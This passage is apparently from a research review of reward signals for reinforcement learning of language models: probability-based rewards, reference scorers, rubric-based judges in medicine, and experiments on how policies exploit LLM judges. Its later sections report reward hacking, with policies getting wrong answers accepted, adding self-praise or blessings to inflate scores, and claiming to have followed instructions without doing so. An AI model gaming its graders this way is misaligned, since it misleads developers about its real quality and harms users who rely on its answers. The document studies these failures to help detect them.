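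*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. It tests verifiers that check answers against rubric criteria, but does not examine which errors lead to which outcomes. Its conclusion may hold for errors scattered across many kinds of answer but fail for a single flaw that the policy can exploit repeatedly.

### Using the policy's own probabilities

Two papers from 2025 do without a verifier. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), which calls its method VeriFree, the policy first writes out its reasoning. The system then replaces the policy's final answer with the reference and calculates how likely the policy was to write the reference at that point. This probability is the reward:

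R = π(a | x, z) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

Here x is the question, z is the policy's reasoning and a is the reference answer, which has T tokens. Each p is the probability of one of those tokens, given everything before it. Good reasoning should make the reference answer more likely.

R is the share of final answers that would match the reference exactly if the policy wrote many of them after the same reasoning. Calculating this share directly gives a less noisy reward than sampling one answer and scoring it 0 or 1.

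Multiplying the token probabilities means that a single unlikely token can bring the reward close to zero. *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities instead. The table shows both versions for the physics question above, with made-up probabilities for the three tokens of "4.9 J".

| Result of the reasoning | "4." | "9" | "J" | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 J | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
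| 4.2 J | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 4.9 N·m | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

Both versions give the highest reward to the reasoning that leads to the reference. Neither clearly distinguishes a wrong number from a correct answer in another unit, because the formula treats every token alike, whether or not it changes the meaning. The method shares this weakness with the rule-based program, although it gives partial rewards where the program gives zero.

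Both papers compared their method with training on General-Reasoner's verifier and reported results as good or slightly better. VeriFree ran that baseline itself, with the other settings unchanged. RLPR trained only on the non-mathematical questions from Ma and colleagues' collection, but tested the policy on mathematics as well. Without a verifier, there is no second model to train and run, or for the policy to fool.

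However, these tests used questions with short answers, and the formula is poorly suited to long answers. If the reference has 200 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.8, the product is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Averaging avoids such tiny numbers, but most tokens in a long text are easy to predict from the words just before them, so the average would depend little on the quality of the reasoning.

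### PrefBERT: comparing long answers with a reference

Requiring an answer to be equivalent to the reference is too strict for answers of a paragraph or more, because two good explanations of the same thing can differ in content and order. In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues therefore trained a scorer, PrefBERT, to rate how good an answer is relative to a reference. PrefBERT, which has only 150 million parameters, reads the reference and the answer and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

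The training data consisted of about 19,000 examples from three existing collections, each with a reference, an answer and a rating s from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to targets with

target = (s − 1) / 4,

so that a rating of 4 became 0.75. They did not collect any new human ratings.

In one of their examples, PrefBERT separated a good answer from a bad one better than other scorers did. The task was to write 66 words in support of a petition to save a television series. One answer ran to 688 words and disputed the request, and a person rated it 1. The other followed the prompt in 58 words and was rated 4. PrefBERT gave them 0.45 and 0.82, while ROUGE-L gave them 0.06 and 0.08. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, scored the bad answer slightly higher, as did a reward model with 3 billion parameters. PrefBERT's score for the bad answer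 was still too high, since a rating of 1 corresponds to a target of 0.

Liang and colleagues then used each of these four scorers as the reward in GRPO. They trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 29,500 prompts, which included requests for simple explanations, emails, stories and poems. GPT-4, which was also given the reference answers, rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5.

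The models trained with ROUGE-L or BERTScore received lower ratings than the models they started from. Many of the references came from Reddit or from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and their poor quality may partly explain the result, as in OpenAI's test of ROUGE.

The 3B models trained with PrefBERT and with the larger reward model both received higher ratings than an untrained 7B model. According to the paper's abstract, small models trained this way also beat the 32B version, but according to its discussion of the results, the 32B and 72B versions did better. Human experts judged PrefBERT a better source of reward than the traditional metrics.

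The larger reward model scored answers without a reference, so the experiment does not show that a reference was necessary. PrefBERT's clearest advantage is that it is 20 times smaller and so takes less compute to run. GPT-4 also graded with the same reference that PrefBERT had used in training, which may have favoured policies that had learned to write answers resembling it.

PrefBERT's input does not include the prompt, so its only information about the task comes from the reference. It can penalise a 688-word answer because the reference is much shorter, but it cannot directly detect that the user set a limit.

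### Where a reference runs out

Creative writing shows the limits of both kinds of check. A program can verify that a story has fewer than 500 words, but a dull story can pass that check as easily as a good one. In Lambert and colleagues' training, any answer that met its constraint earned the full 10 points, however badly it was written. Guo and colleagues say that dependable rewards are hard to build for writing. For tasks without a dependable reward, they used examples prepared by human annotators and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

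A reference contains more information about quality than a word limit does, but it is only one of the answers that a prompt allows. This is especially clear for some of the prompts in Liang and colleagues' training set, because a language model wrote them to fit existing texts, which then served as the references. Another writer given the same prompt could produce an equally good story with a different plot, narrator and tone, and a scorer that compares it with the original has no sound basis for ranking the two.

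## Scoring by checklist: Rubrics as Rewards in medicine and science

A rubric lists the important points of a reference answer without its wording, so differently written answers can meet the same criteria. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), language-model researchers took the idea from education, where teachers use rubrics to make marking more consistent.

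OpenAI's rule-based rewards used one set of statements for each type of request. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, instead gave every prompt its own rubric.

### Turning a reference answer into criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and its o3-mini wrote the science ones. The researchers told the models to write 7 to 20 criteria per question, each clear enough for a non-expert to apply without looking anything up. The rubrics had an average of 7.5 criteria.

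Each criterion is labeled *essential* (critical facts and safety checks), *important* (key reasoning), *optional* (useful extras), or *pitfall* (common mistakes).

One question describes a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full dose as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, then recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric labels using this formula and recommending about 150 as essential, explaining why the first dose is only partial as important, and interpreting one of the blood values as optional.

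The criterion includes the right dose, so the judge doesn't have to supply it. This makes judging much easier, but any error in the reference carries over into the reward.

Gunjal and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged them.

### Two ways to combine the criteria

In the *explicit* method, the judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program calculates a weighted average:

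r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k).

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, the weights add up to 2.9. An answer that misses only the important criterion scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76.

In the *implicit* method, the judge receives the whole rubric with its labels, weights the criteria itself, and gives the answer a single grade from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. With 16 answers per prompt, this takes 16 judgments, whereas checking 7.5 criteria separately for each answer takes 120.

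The implicit method gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights hard to tune, but the explicit method lets a developer trace a low reward to a particular criterion.

Pitfalls also need careful wording. Gunjal and colleagues intended the weight of 0.9 for pitfalls worded positively, such as saying that the response avoids misinformation. But their instructions to the rubric writer asked for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the bicarbonate rubric has one about not mentioning the risks of overcorrection. A judge that took this pitfall literally would mark it as met when the response left out the warning, and the weighted average would reward the omission. This may be one reason removing the pitfalls made no difference in a later test. Gunjal and colleagues suggest another, that models are bad at anticipating which mistakes matter.

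### HealthBench and its grader

The main medical test was HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for judging the answers and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

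In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) show how a rubric scores their assistant's answer to a clinician asking about a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding after treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for emergency help in the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant met only the fluids criterion, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, which counts as zero.

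Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were specific to a conversation. The rest came from 34 *consensus criteria* that many conversations share.

GPT-4.1 grades each criterion separately. OpenAI tested it against 60,896 physician judgments using *macro-F1*, which averages the grader's F1 on "met" and on "not met" so that both verdicts count equally. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

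According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as agreement between two physicians. The test covered only the 34 consensus criteria, so it is weaker evidence about the conversation-specific criteria that make up most of a rubric.

Stricter wording or better-calibrated physicians would probably not raise this agreement much. Differences in leniency between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Nearly all the rest depended on the particular case. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect on disagreement, but missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled its odds, so adding the missing context to the conversations might help a little.

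### Where the medical knowledge came from

For their most informative comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on another 1,000. HealthBench has both physicians' rubrics and clinician-approved answers, so they could vary what the judge received.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge grades from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
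| Judge grades from 1 to 10 against a reference | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric, from a reference | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference raised the score by 7.8 points. A rubric written without a reference raised it by 8.1 points, so listing the requirements before grading helps even when the list adds no outside knowledge. A rubric written from a reference raised the score by 12 points.

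In the best run, a clinician approved an answer and a model turned it into scoring criteria. This worked about as well as having physicians write the criteria themselves. Imitating expert answers worked worst, so the experts' knowledge was more useful for judging the policy's own answers than as text to copy.

The gap between the last two rows is small enough that it could be due to chance, since what appears to be the same recipe scored 35.9% here and 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments. The reference still seems to help. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without one, and the policies trained on them scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, all below 35.9%. But the best of these, trained on rubrics by GPT-4o, scored within a point of the policy trained on physician-written rubrics.

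The rubrics also have to fit the prompt. In the main experiment, a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors, did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. Rubrics helped weak judges most. Adding a rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

These results share a weakness in that training and testing were so alike. Both used a language model to score answers against rubrics, and in the main experiment that model was GPT-4o-mini both times. If it scores a vague mention of a risk as a proper warning, the policy learns to write vague mentions and the test counts them as correct. A judge's biases can distort training however good the criteria are, and no physicians rated the trained models' answers.

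GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test in graduate-level science, provides a partial check because its correct answers are known. Gunjal and colleagues ran it ten times with the options in different orders. The policy trained with rubrics on science questions scored up to 7% higher than the one trained with plain 1-to-10 grading, a relative gain equivalent to going from 35% to about 37.5%. On HealthBench, the relative gain was up to 31%. The science result suggests that rubric training improved more than the policy's ability to score well with a rubric judge, but there is no such check on the much larger gain in medicine.

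### Criteria that models leave out

Most developers who want a rubric for a new prompt have no approved answer to start from. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write criteria from the prompt alone. They selected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, favouring pairs where the worse answer looked better, for instance because it was at least 1.5 times as long. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists.

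Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human one. The table shows how often it chose the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Some judges did worse than chance without a rubric because Zhang and colleagues had chosen pairs that would mislead them. The large gain from human rubrics shows that the judges could usually apply the right criteria when given them but failed to generate them on their own.

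In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that makes up a rate of 3% scores higher than one that asks. Another user wants a program that converts every possible SQL database query into a different query language, which isn't feasible. The human rubric rewards saying so, while the model's rubric calls for particular software libraries that the user never mentioned.

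Five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the criteria in the human rubrics. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated had no match there, though some of these may still be reasonable. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% even when it sampled up to 32 rubrics, but reached 75.4% with only two of the human criteria.

This seems to conflict with the Scale AI experiment, where even rubrics written without a reference trained a fairly good policy. The results probably differ because RubricBench concentrates on questions that contain traps. A rubric that omits half of what matters can still separate most good answers from bad ones on an ordinary medical question, but when the question has a false premise, the missing criterion may be the only one that matters. Reinforcement learning could make these rare errors common by rewarding the policy for confidently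 answering questions it should have challenged.

Asking for criteria from several points of view may recover some of the missing ones. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, had GPT-4o write separate criteria as a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. For a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, the combined rubric rewarded saying that this was impractical, whereas a single evaluator's rubric rewarded listing all the companies. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with the combined rubrics scored 3.4 points higher on the hard part of HealthBench than one trained with the best single-evaluator method.

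### Revising rubrics during training

A good rubric can also stop being useful as the policy improves. Once all the answers to a prompt meet every criterion, they get the same score, and GRPO has no differences to learn from, even if the policy still makes mistakes that the rubric doesn't cover.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. Both start from the same small model, with separate sets of added weights. At each step, the policy writes four answers and the rubric writer produces several rubrics for the same prompt. A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer with every rubric, and each answer's reward is its average score.

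The rubric writer's reward has four equally weighted parts. The first is the standard deviation of the scores that a rubric gives the answers. A rubric that gives all four answers 0.8 earns nothing for this part, while one that gives them 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 earns 0.22. The second part rewards criteria that differ from one another. A criterion can separate the answers on something trivial, so the other two parts use the rubrics that HealthBench's physicians wrote. The third measures how closely the new rubric resembles the physicians' rubric. The fourth measures how much the policy's answers improve, by the physicians' standard, when the policy revises them using the new rubric.

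The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. The first two columns give the percentage of available points earned on the hard part of HealthBench and on Scale AI's medical questions. MT-Bench is a general conversation test, graded from 1 to 10. All the reinforcement-learning runs started from the model in the second row.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | Scale AI medical | MT-Bench, first turn |
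|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 |
| Imitating a stronger model | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 |
| Fixed rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 |
| Revised rubrics, tied to the physicians' | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 |
| Revised rubrics, not tied to the physicians' | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 |

Training on fixed rubrics improved the HealthBench score but lowered the other two, as if the policy had learned HealthBench's rubrics but become worse at answering in general. Revising the rubrics without using the physicians' rubrics had a similar effect. Only the version that combined revision with the physicians' criteria improved on both medical tests.

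The size of the benefit is uncertain. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge in both training and testing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the lead over fixed rubrics on HealthBench Hard shrank from 8.9 points to 3.9. A competing method that updates its rubrics using an outside model scored 8.0 with the smaller model and 37.7 with the larger one, which suggests that some of these training runs are unstable.

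### Judges that can run code

Even with a complete rubric, language models often misjudge mechanical requirements, such as a word limit, when they only read the text. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a judge with 4 billion parameters that can write and run short Python programs. It uses a program to count words, search for forbidden terms or check a format, and reads the answer to decide whether it is relevant or well argued.

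To create training examples, Liu and Wang had a larger model write a rubric for each of 41,388 prompts and then grade two answers separately, without knowing which one people had preferred. They kept the 30,310 cases in which the model's scores agreed with that preference. The model had run a program in 59% of the gradings. The judge trained on these examples, paired with a rubric writer of the same size, was more accurate on average than 8-billion-parameter reward models that use rubrics to compare pairs of answers. The lead was clearest on tests of following instructions.

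Higher accuracy again did not always make a model more useful for training. Training with the most accurate of those larger models produced a policy that claimed in its answers to have followed the instructions but did worse than the untrained policy on IFEval, which tests checkable constraints. Liu and Wang also found that training their rubric writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct preferences, made it more accurate but made its rubrics less like those of experts.

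Python code can count words but can't check whether a claimed drug interaction is real. The bicarbonate rubric avoids this problem by stating the dose. But if the answer also contains a made-up side effect that no criterion mentions, the judge can only use its own knowledge to check it. Other systems give the judge search results to check such claims, but searching slows grading and depends on finding a reliable source.

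### Criteria that other criteria cannot offset

Another problem with fixed weights is that an answer can make up for a serious error by doing well elsewhere. In the four-criterion example, an answer that fails only the essential criterion scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, the same as one that fails both the important and the optional criteria. GRPO would treat a wrong dose and an incomplete explanation as equally bad, although under the instructions for writing the rubrics, an answer without an essential point is invalid.

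*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. The answer with the wrong dose would then earn 0, while the one with the incomplete explanation would keep its 0.66.

Liu and Wang get a similar effect by ranking answers first by the number of firm requirements they meet:

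score = firm requirements met + (average quality grade) / 101.

Quality grades run from 0 to 100, so the second term is always less than 1. An answer that meets three requirements with an average grade of 40 scores 3.40, higher than the 2.99 for an answer that meets two requirements with an average grade of 100.

Yu and colleagues tested their method on questions about images, using three collections of training data. Models trained with it averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models trained with a simple check of the final answer. That gain comes from the method as a whole, which also uses a program to check any criterion with a definite value. A language model first extracts the value from the answer without seeing the correct value, so it can't copy it.

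On hard prompts, every answer may miss an essential point, and setting the reward to zero then gives the better answers no more than the rest. It is also unclear how much the weights matter when the judge gives one overall grade. In Scale AI's experiments, the HealthBench score was 37.2% with labels in the rubrics and 38.8% without them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important criteria were still useful.

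### From rating answers to writing and auditing criteria

With rubrics, experts state in advance what a good answer must contain instead of rating each answer. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the investment company Vanguard did this for a model that rewrites questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the user's intent and the names mentioned. They checked a judge's scores against expert grades before using the judge in training.

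Training then used about 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, so the judge applied the experts' criteria to roughly 632,000 rewrites. On one measure of search quality, results were up to 6% better than with a simple pass-or-fail reward. The new reward combined the rubric score with a direct measure of whether the search found the answer, so it is unclear how much the experts' criteria contributed.

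One rubric was enough there because every prompt posed the same task. Medical questions need different criteria, so writing them takes much more work. Hours and costs are harder to find than counts of criteria and experts, but the counts allow a rough comparison. Grading 16 answers to each of HealthBench's 5,000 prompts, at five minutes per answer, would take about 6,700 hours. Writing its 48,000 criteria would take less time if each took under about eight minutes. Developers can also reuse the criteria for later policies, as they can a reward model.

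Checking the criteria and the judge also takes expert time. *ClinConsensus* (2026) used two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, to validate the automatic grader for a Chinese medical benchmark. Each group graded 5,750 answers, making up to 30 decisions per answer. This check was far larger than the one at Vanguard, but a developer would not need to repeat it for every training run.

Expert-written criteria also need auditing. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a system for generating and refining rubrics, describes a review of many expert-written rubrics to check that they were good enough to serve as a standard. The study excluded many datasets. An auditor can spot a wrong or trivial criterion by reading the list, but a missing one is harder to notice. Finding it may require writing a separate list first, as RubricBench's annotators did, or reading high-scoring answers for flaws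 the rubric didn't penalise.

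## Two experiments that compare an LLM judge's score with true quality

When developers train a policy on open-ended prompts, the judge's score is usually their only running measure of quality. A rising score may mean better answers or that the policy has found something the judge overrates, and the training log looks the same either way. Gao and colleagues could tell the two apart only because they treated a larger model's scores as the true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that a judge has many biases at once, which makes a rise hard to trace to any one of them, and that nobody knows at which step the exploitation began. Developers often notice it only after the training run has gone wrong.

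Two experiments from 2026 avoid this problem. One uses mathematics problems with known answers but hides the answers from the judge, which has to assess each solution by reading it, as it would an essay. The other keeps an open-ended task, adds a known flaw to the judge, and records the score with and without the flaw.

### Mathematics with the answers hidden from the judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Both policies were first trained to imitate 2,000 worked solutions. The judge was given a problem and a proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's next word. Training ran for 150 to 250 GRPO steps with no KL penalty, and each step used eight answers to each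 of eight problems.

Before training, Wang set a threshold for each pairing of judge and policy at the score that 80% of correct answers reached. Answers above the threshold count as accepted. The table shows results for seven of the 12 pairings on 200 problems that were not used in training.

| Policy | Judge | Accepted, start | Accepted, step 150 | Correct, start | Correct, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
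| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Under the 3B judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. By then, at least 66 of every 100 answers were wrong but accepted, so the judge was accepting at least 88% of wrong answers. Average accuracy never rose by more than 0.037 in any of the 12 pairings, roughly what chance alone could produce. The curves therefore lack the early improvement that Gao and colleagues saw. The policies exploited errors that the judges were making from the start.

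The accepted answers look like ordinary schoolwork. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge, the strongest of the Qwen judges, gave this answer a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

A policy might fail to improve because the training recipe is poor, so Wang repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), which shows that the recipe could improve this policy even though the judges' rewards did not. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022 (interval −0.015 to 0.059), so its lack of improvement under a judge's reward can't be attributed to the judge. With the true reward, the 0.5B policy still solved 0.32 of the original 200 problems at step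 150, so the recipe alone does not explain the fall in accuracy to 0.25, let alone the fall to 0.02.

Even a developer who tracked accuracy on the training problems could have missed the failure, because this accuracy rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the 1.5B policy under the 3B judge, it rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Wang tested this policy on held-out problems after 50 steps. Its accuracy had risen by 0.23 when it sampled its words at random, as in training, but by only 0.035, which could be chance, when it always chose the most probable word. Training had mostly made the random samples agree with the answer that the policy already favoured. This helps anyone who samples answers at random, but the policy had not learned to solve noticeably more problems. The same happened in the first 50 steps of training with the true reward.

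Wang built on an earlier result with a different training method. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter model write answers to GSM8K problems, judge them itself, and train directly on its own preferences. The share of answers it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Accuracy was so low because the model had to answer without written reasoning. Zhou points out that this matters, because

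acceptance − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy.

The judge's score can exceed true accuracy by at most the fraction of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason in writing and started with an accuracy of 0.84, the gap after training was only 0.09. The gap can therefore be largest when a weak model is trained on hard problems, as in both experiments.

### The judge's own accuracy or its lead over the policy

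Developers would like to use an existing model to judge the next, more capable one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. If reward hacking depends on how much stronger the judge is than the policy, a judge that works today will become exploitable as policies improve, but if it depends only on the judge's own accuracy, the same judge should work about as well against a stronger policy.

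Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind weakened a judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it sooner. But the change reduced both the judge's accuracy and its lead over the policy, so we can't tell from this experiment which reduction led to the earlier exploitation.

Wang tried to separate the two by pairing the same judges with different policies. The depth of exploitation is

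h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training and F is the share it accepts now. For the 3B judge and the 0.5B policy, F went from 26.5% to 86%, so h is 0.81. The policy had overcome about four-fifths of the judge's original resistance to wrong answers. Wang measured a judge's accuracy as the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

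One comparison is evidence against the importance of the judge's lead over the policy. The 3B judge has a larger lead over the 0.5B policy, in both size and skill, than the 7B judge has over the 1.5B policy. If the lead were important, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. But h reached one half after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and about 90 with the 7B judge, and the final depth was 0.82 with the 3B judge and 0.41 with the 7B judge. A second comparison of this kind had a result in the same direction.

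The full set of 12 pairings is less decisive. The depth of exploitation has a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's accuracy (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with its lead (−0.80 to 0.34). The interval for the difference between these correlations just reaches zero, so the evidence doesn't clearly favor accuracy. For the speed of exploitation, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. With only two policies, the judge's accuracy and its lead rise and fall almost together. The pairings also share judges and policies, so these intervals are too narrow.

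The 12 pairings also don't properly test a judge weaker than the policy, the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well (0.585 against 0.61). It also came from a different model family, which complicates the comparison. The policy did not exploit this judge sooner than it exploited a judge of its own size.

Within each model family, policies exploited the larger judge less deeply, although for one family the interval for the difference touches zero. Across families, a judge's size is a poor guide to how deeply it is exploited. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the 0.5B policy reached an exploitation depth of 0.37 with Qwen, 0.67 with Llama and 0.85 with OLMo-2.

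These results come from a single-author preprint. Wang directed the project, while an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the computations and drafted the paper. Wang wrote and locked the plan for each stage before running it, which protects against picking favourable results, but added the analysis of held-out accuracy afterwards. Each pairing had two to four runs. The judges answered in a single word, without reasoning first, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a judge's score and true accuracy can diverge from the first steps of training, but its rates may not apply to the larger reasoning judges that developers now use.

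### CHERRL: adding a known bias to a rubric judge

School mathematics has right answers, and an essay or a piece of medical advice does not. Wang and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities, therefore built a testing environment called CHERRL for tasks graded with rubrics. Its reward is

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b.

The clean score comes from an ordinary LLM judge with a rubric. A second judge checks only for one feature, such as the answer praising itself, and sets b to 1 if it finds that feature and 0 otherwise. Suppose one answer has a clean score of 0.9, and another has a clean score of 0.6 but praises itself. The second answer's total is 1.1, so training favors it even though it is worse. Training uses the total, but the researchers also record the clean score so they can see when the two diverge.

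The researchers trained a policy with 4 billion parameters by GRPO on two collections of prompts, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench. On each, they separately tested four biases: a bonus for particular words, a blessing or friendly closing, self-praise, and a fixed structure. In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the bonus for blessings on instruction prompts and the bonus for structure on health prompts, the policy did not exploit the bonus, probably because it rarely produced those features there.

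The table shows test scores after training. The health column gives HealthBench scores, and the other column shows how policies trained on instructions scored on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions.

| Training | Health questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean judge | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 | – |
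| Bonus for fixed structure | – | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

On health questions, training with the clean judge raised the score by 4.6 points, while training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it by 6.7. With the other two biases, the policy improved slightly but missed most of the possible gain. A developer who tested only the final model could have taken either of those two runs for a modest success. On instructions, all three biases that the policy exploited made it worse than it was at the start.

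General benchmarks did not reliably reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the learned habits also raised the policy's score with the benchmark's judge.

The clean score comes from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Clean" means only that nobody added a bonus to the score, and the model has biases of its own. HealthBench scores also come from an LLM grader, so some of the rise to 47.4 could reflect features that both graders overrate. The policy trained with the clean judge on health questions got worse at writing, falling from 4.5 to 4.1 on a separate benchmark. The instruction-following results are more reliable because IFBench uses requirements that a program can check.

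The policies began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. Wang and colleagues dated the start of reward hacking to the step at which a clear gap between the total and clean scores appeared together with frequent use of the rewarded feature in the highest-scoring answers. On health questions, this happened at step 68 for blessings, step 91 for particular words and step 460 for self-praise. The timing fits how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. The odds that an answer contained a blessing were about the same for good and poor answers, while the odds of self-praise were only 0.57 times as high for good answers. Training for quality at first made self-praise less common, so the policy took longer to learn that it raised the score.

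After that, habits that were easier to produce spread faster. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each habit, it managed self-praise in 95% of attempts but the fixed structure in only 66%, and the structure spread most slowly in training. These patterns held when the bonus was changed from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0.

However, an added bonus is simpler than a natural bias because it is always worth the same amount and applies whenever the second judge detects the feature. CHERRL shows how training exploits a flaw once a judge has it, but provides little evidence of how many such flaws an ordinary judge has.

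### Biases that judges already have

Earlier studies found that LLM judges favour long answers, flattery, claims to be correct and certain surface forms. Wang and colleagues drew on these studies for their four biases. Some judges also favour an answer because of its position, as Google's researchers found with PaLM 2. Recent training experiments have also measured how strong such preferences can be.

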